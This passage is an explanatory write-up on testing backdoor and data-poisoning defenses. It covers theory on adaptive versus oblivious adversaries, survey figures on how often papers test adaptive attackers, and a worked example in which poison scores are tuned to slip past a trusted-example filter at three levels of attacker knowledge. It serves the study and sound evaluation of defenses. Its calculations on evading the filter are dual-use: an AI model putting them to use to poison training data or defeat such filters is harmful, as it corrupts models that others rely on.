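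*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in testing whether the mean of a normal distribution is zero. In some versions of the problem, $n$ examples are enough against an oblivious adversary who adds data, but roughly $n^{4/3}$ are needed against an adaptive one. The paper gives strong evidence that the gap disappears for algorithms that run in a practical amount of time. When examples can take infinitely many values, more data may not help at all against an adaptive adversary. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that learning is strictly harder against an adaptive adversary who adds data than against an oblivious one.

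Attackers also differ in whether they can choose which examples to corrupt. Someone who edits selected pictures in a public collection can choose, while someone who controls a random few of the contributors can't. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that if the learner has to cope with every distribution of inputs, this choice doesn't affect whether efficient learning is possible at a given corruption rate. For a fixed distribution, it can make an arbitrarily large difference, under a standard assumption from cryptography. For some tasks, for example, efficient learners can tolerate 100 times as much corruption when the corrupted examples are picked at random.

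None of these theorems shows how much keeping the training data secret matters for a particular neural network, but they are a reason to test both kinds of attacker, especially when the defense depends on fine details of a small sample.

### How often researchers test adaptive attackers

Abad and colleagues found an adaptive attacker for 58% of the backdoor defenses in 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Only 48 of the papers came from security conferences, so the difference amounts to about six papers.

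The 58% is the share of papers that considered an attacker they called adaptive, regardless of what that attacker knew. An attacker who knew only the name of the defense would count the same as one who knew the tuning rule and all the training data. The meaning of "adaptive" can vary widely. In the papers described at the start, one adaptive attacker changed inputs at test time, and another trained the victim's model.

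The type of defense adds to the problem, because a single percentage covers defenses whose attackers can know different things about the model. Nearly 60% of the defenses in the survey work on a model after training. The attacker may have trained that model and handed it to the victim, in which case they know its exact weights. About a third work during training, where an attacker who only contributes data can't have the final weights.

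Abad and colleagues also write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know about the defense. This is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure, unless many of the adaptive attackers knew very little. Abad and colleagues recorded the papers' assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and a breakdown by those assumptions would be more informative than the total. They caution that considering an adaptive attacker isn't enough to show that a defense works.

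### One filter and three levels of knowledge

The same defense can support different claims. Suppose each training example has a score, and the scores of clean examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A poisoned example that gets into training does damage equal to its score, and no score can exceed 4. Without a defense, the attacker gives every poisoned example a score of 4.

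The defender has 50 trusted examples and discards any collected example that scores higher than all of them. This removes about 2% of the clean data, because a new clean example has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher than all 50 trusted ones. In the table, a poison that the filter removes counts as zero damage.

| What the attacker knows | Score of the poisons | Average damage per poison | What a paper could claim |
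| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the filter, and doesn't try to hide | 4 | Almost 0 | The filter removes conspicuous poisons |
| Nothing about the filter, but tries to look ordinary | 1 | 1.00 | The filter doesn't stop ordinary-looking poisons |
| The filter and the distribution of clean scores | 1.7 | 1.53 | The filter limits average damage to 1.53 while the trusted examples stay secret |
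| The filter and the 50 trusted examples | Just below the highest trusted score | 2.25 | The filter limits average damage to 2.25 even if the trusted examples leak |

The attacker who knows the filter but hasn't seen the trusted examples has to guess the cutoff. A poison with score $p$ survives if at least one of the 50 trusted examples scores higher, so the attacker maximizes

$$p\,\big(1-\Phi(p)^{50}\big),$$

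where $\Phi(p)$ is the probability that a clean example scores below $p$. The best choice is about 1.7, which survives 90% of the time. The attacker who has seen the examples doesn't have to guess, and the highest of 50 clean scores is 2.25 on average.

The word "limits" is justified here because the calculation covers every score the attacker could choose. With a real network, the researchers could claim only that the attacks they tried did no more damage than this, and they would also have to report how well those attacks worked without the filter. The ordinary-looking poisons do the same damage with or without the filter, so their low score is due to the attacker's caution rather than the defense.

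Comparing the two informed attackers also helps the defender choose a design. With a very large trusted set and a cutoff that removes the same 2% of clean data, the cutoff is almost exactly 2.06. Anyone who knows the distribution can calculate it, so the damage is about 2.06 whether or not the trusted examples leak. With only 50 trusted examples, the damage is 1.53 if they stay secret and 2.25 if they leak. The small set is therefore better for a defender who can keep it secret, and the large set is better for one who expects a leak.
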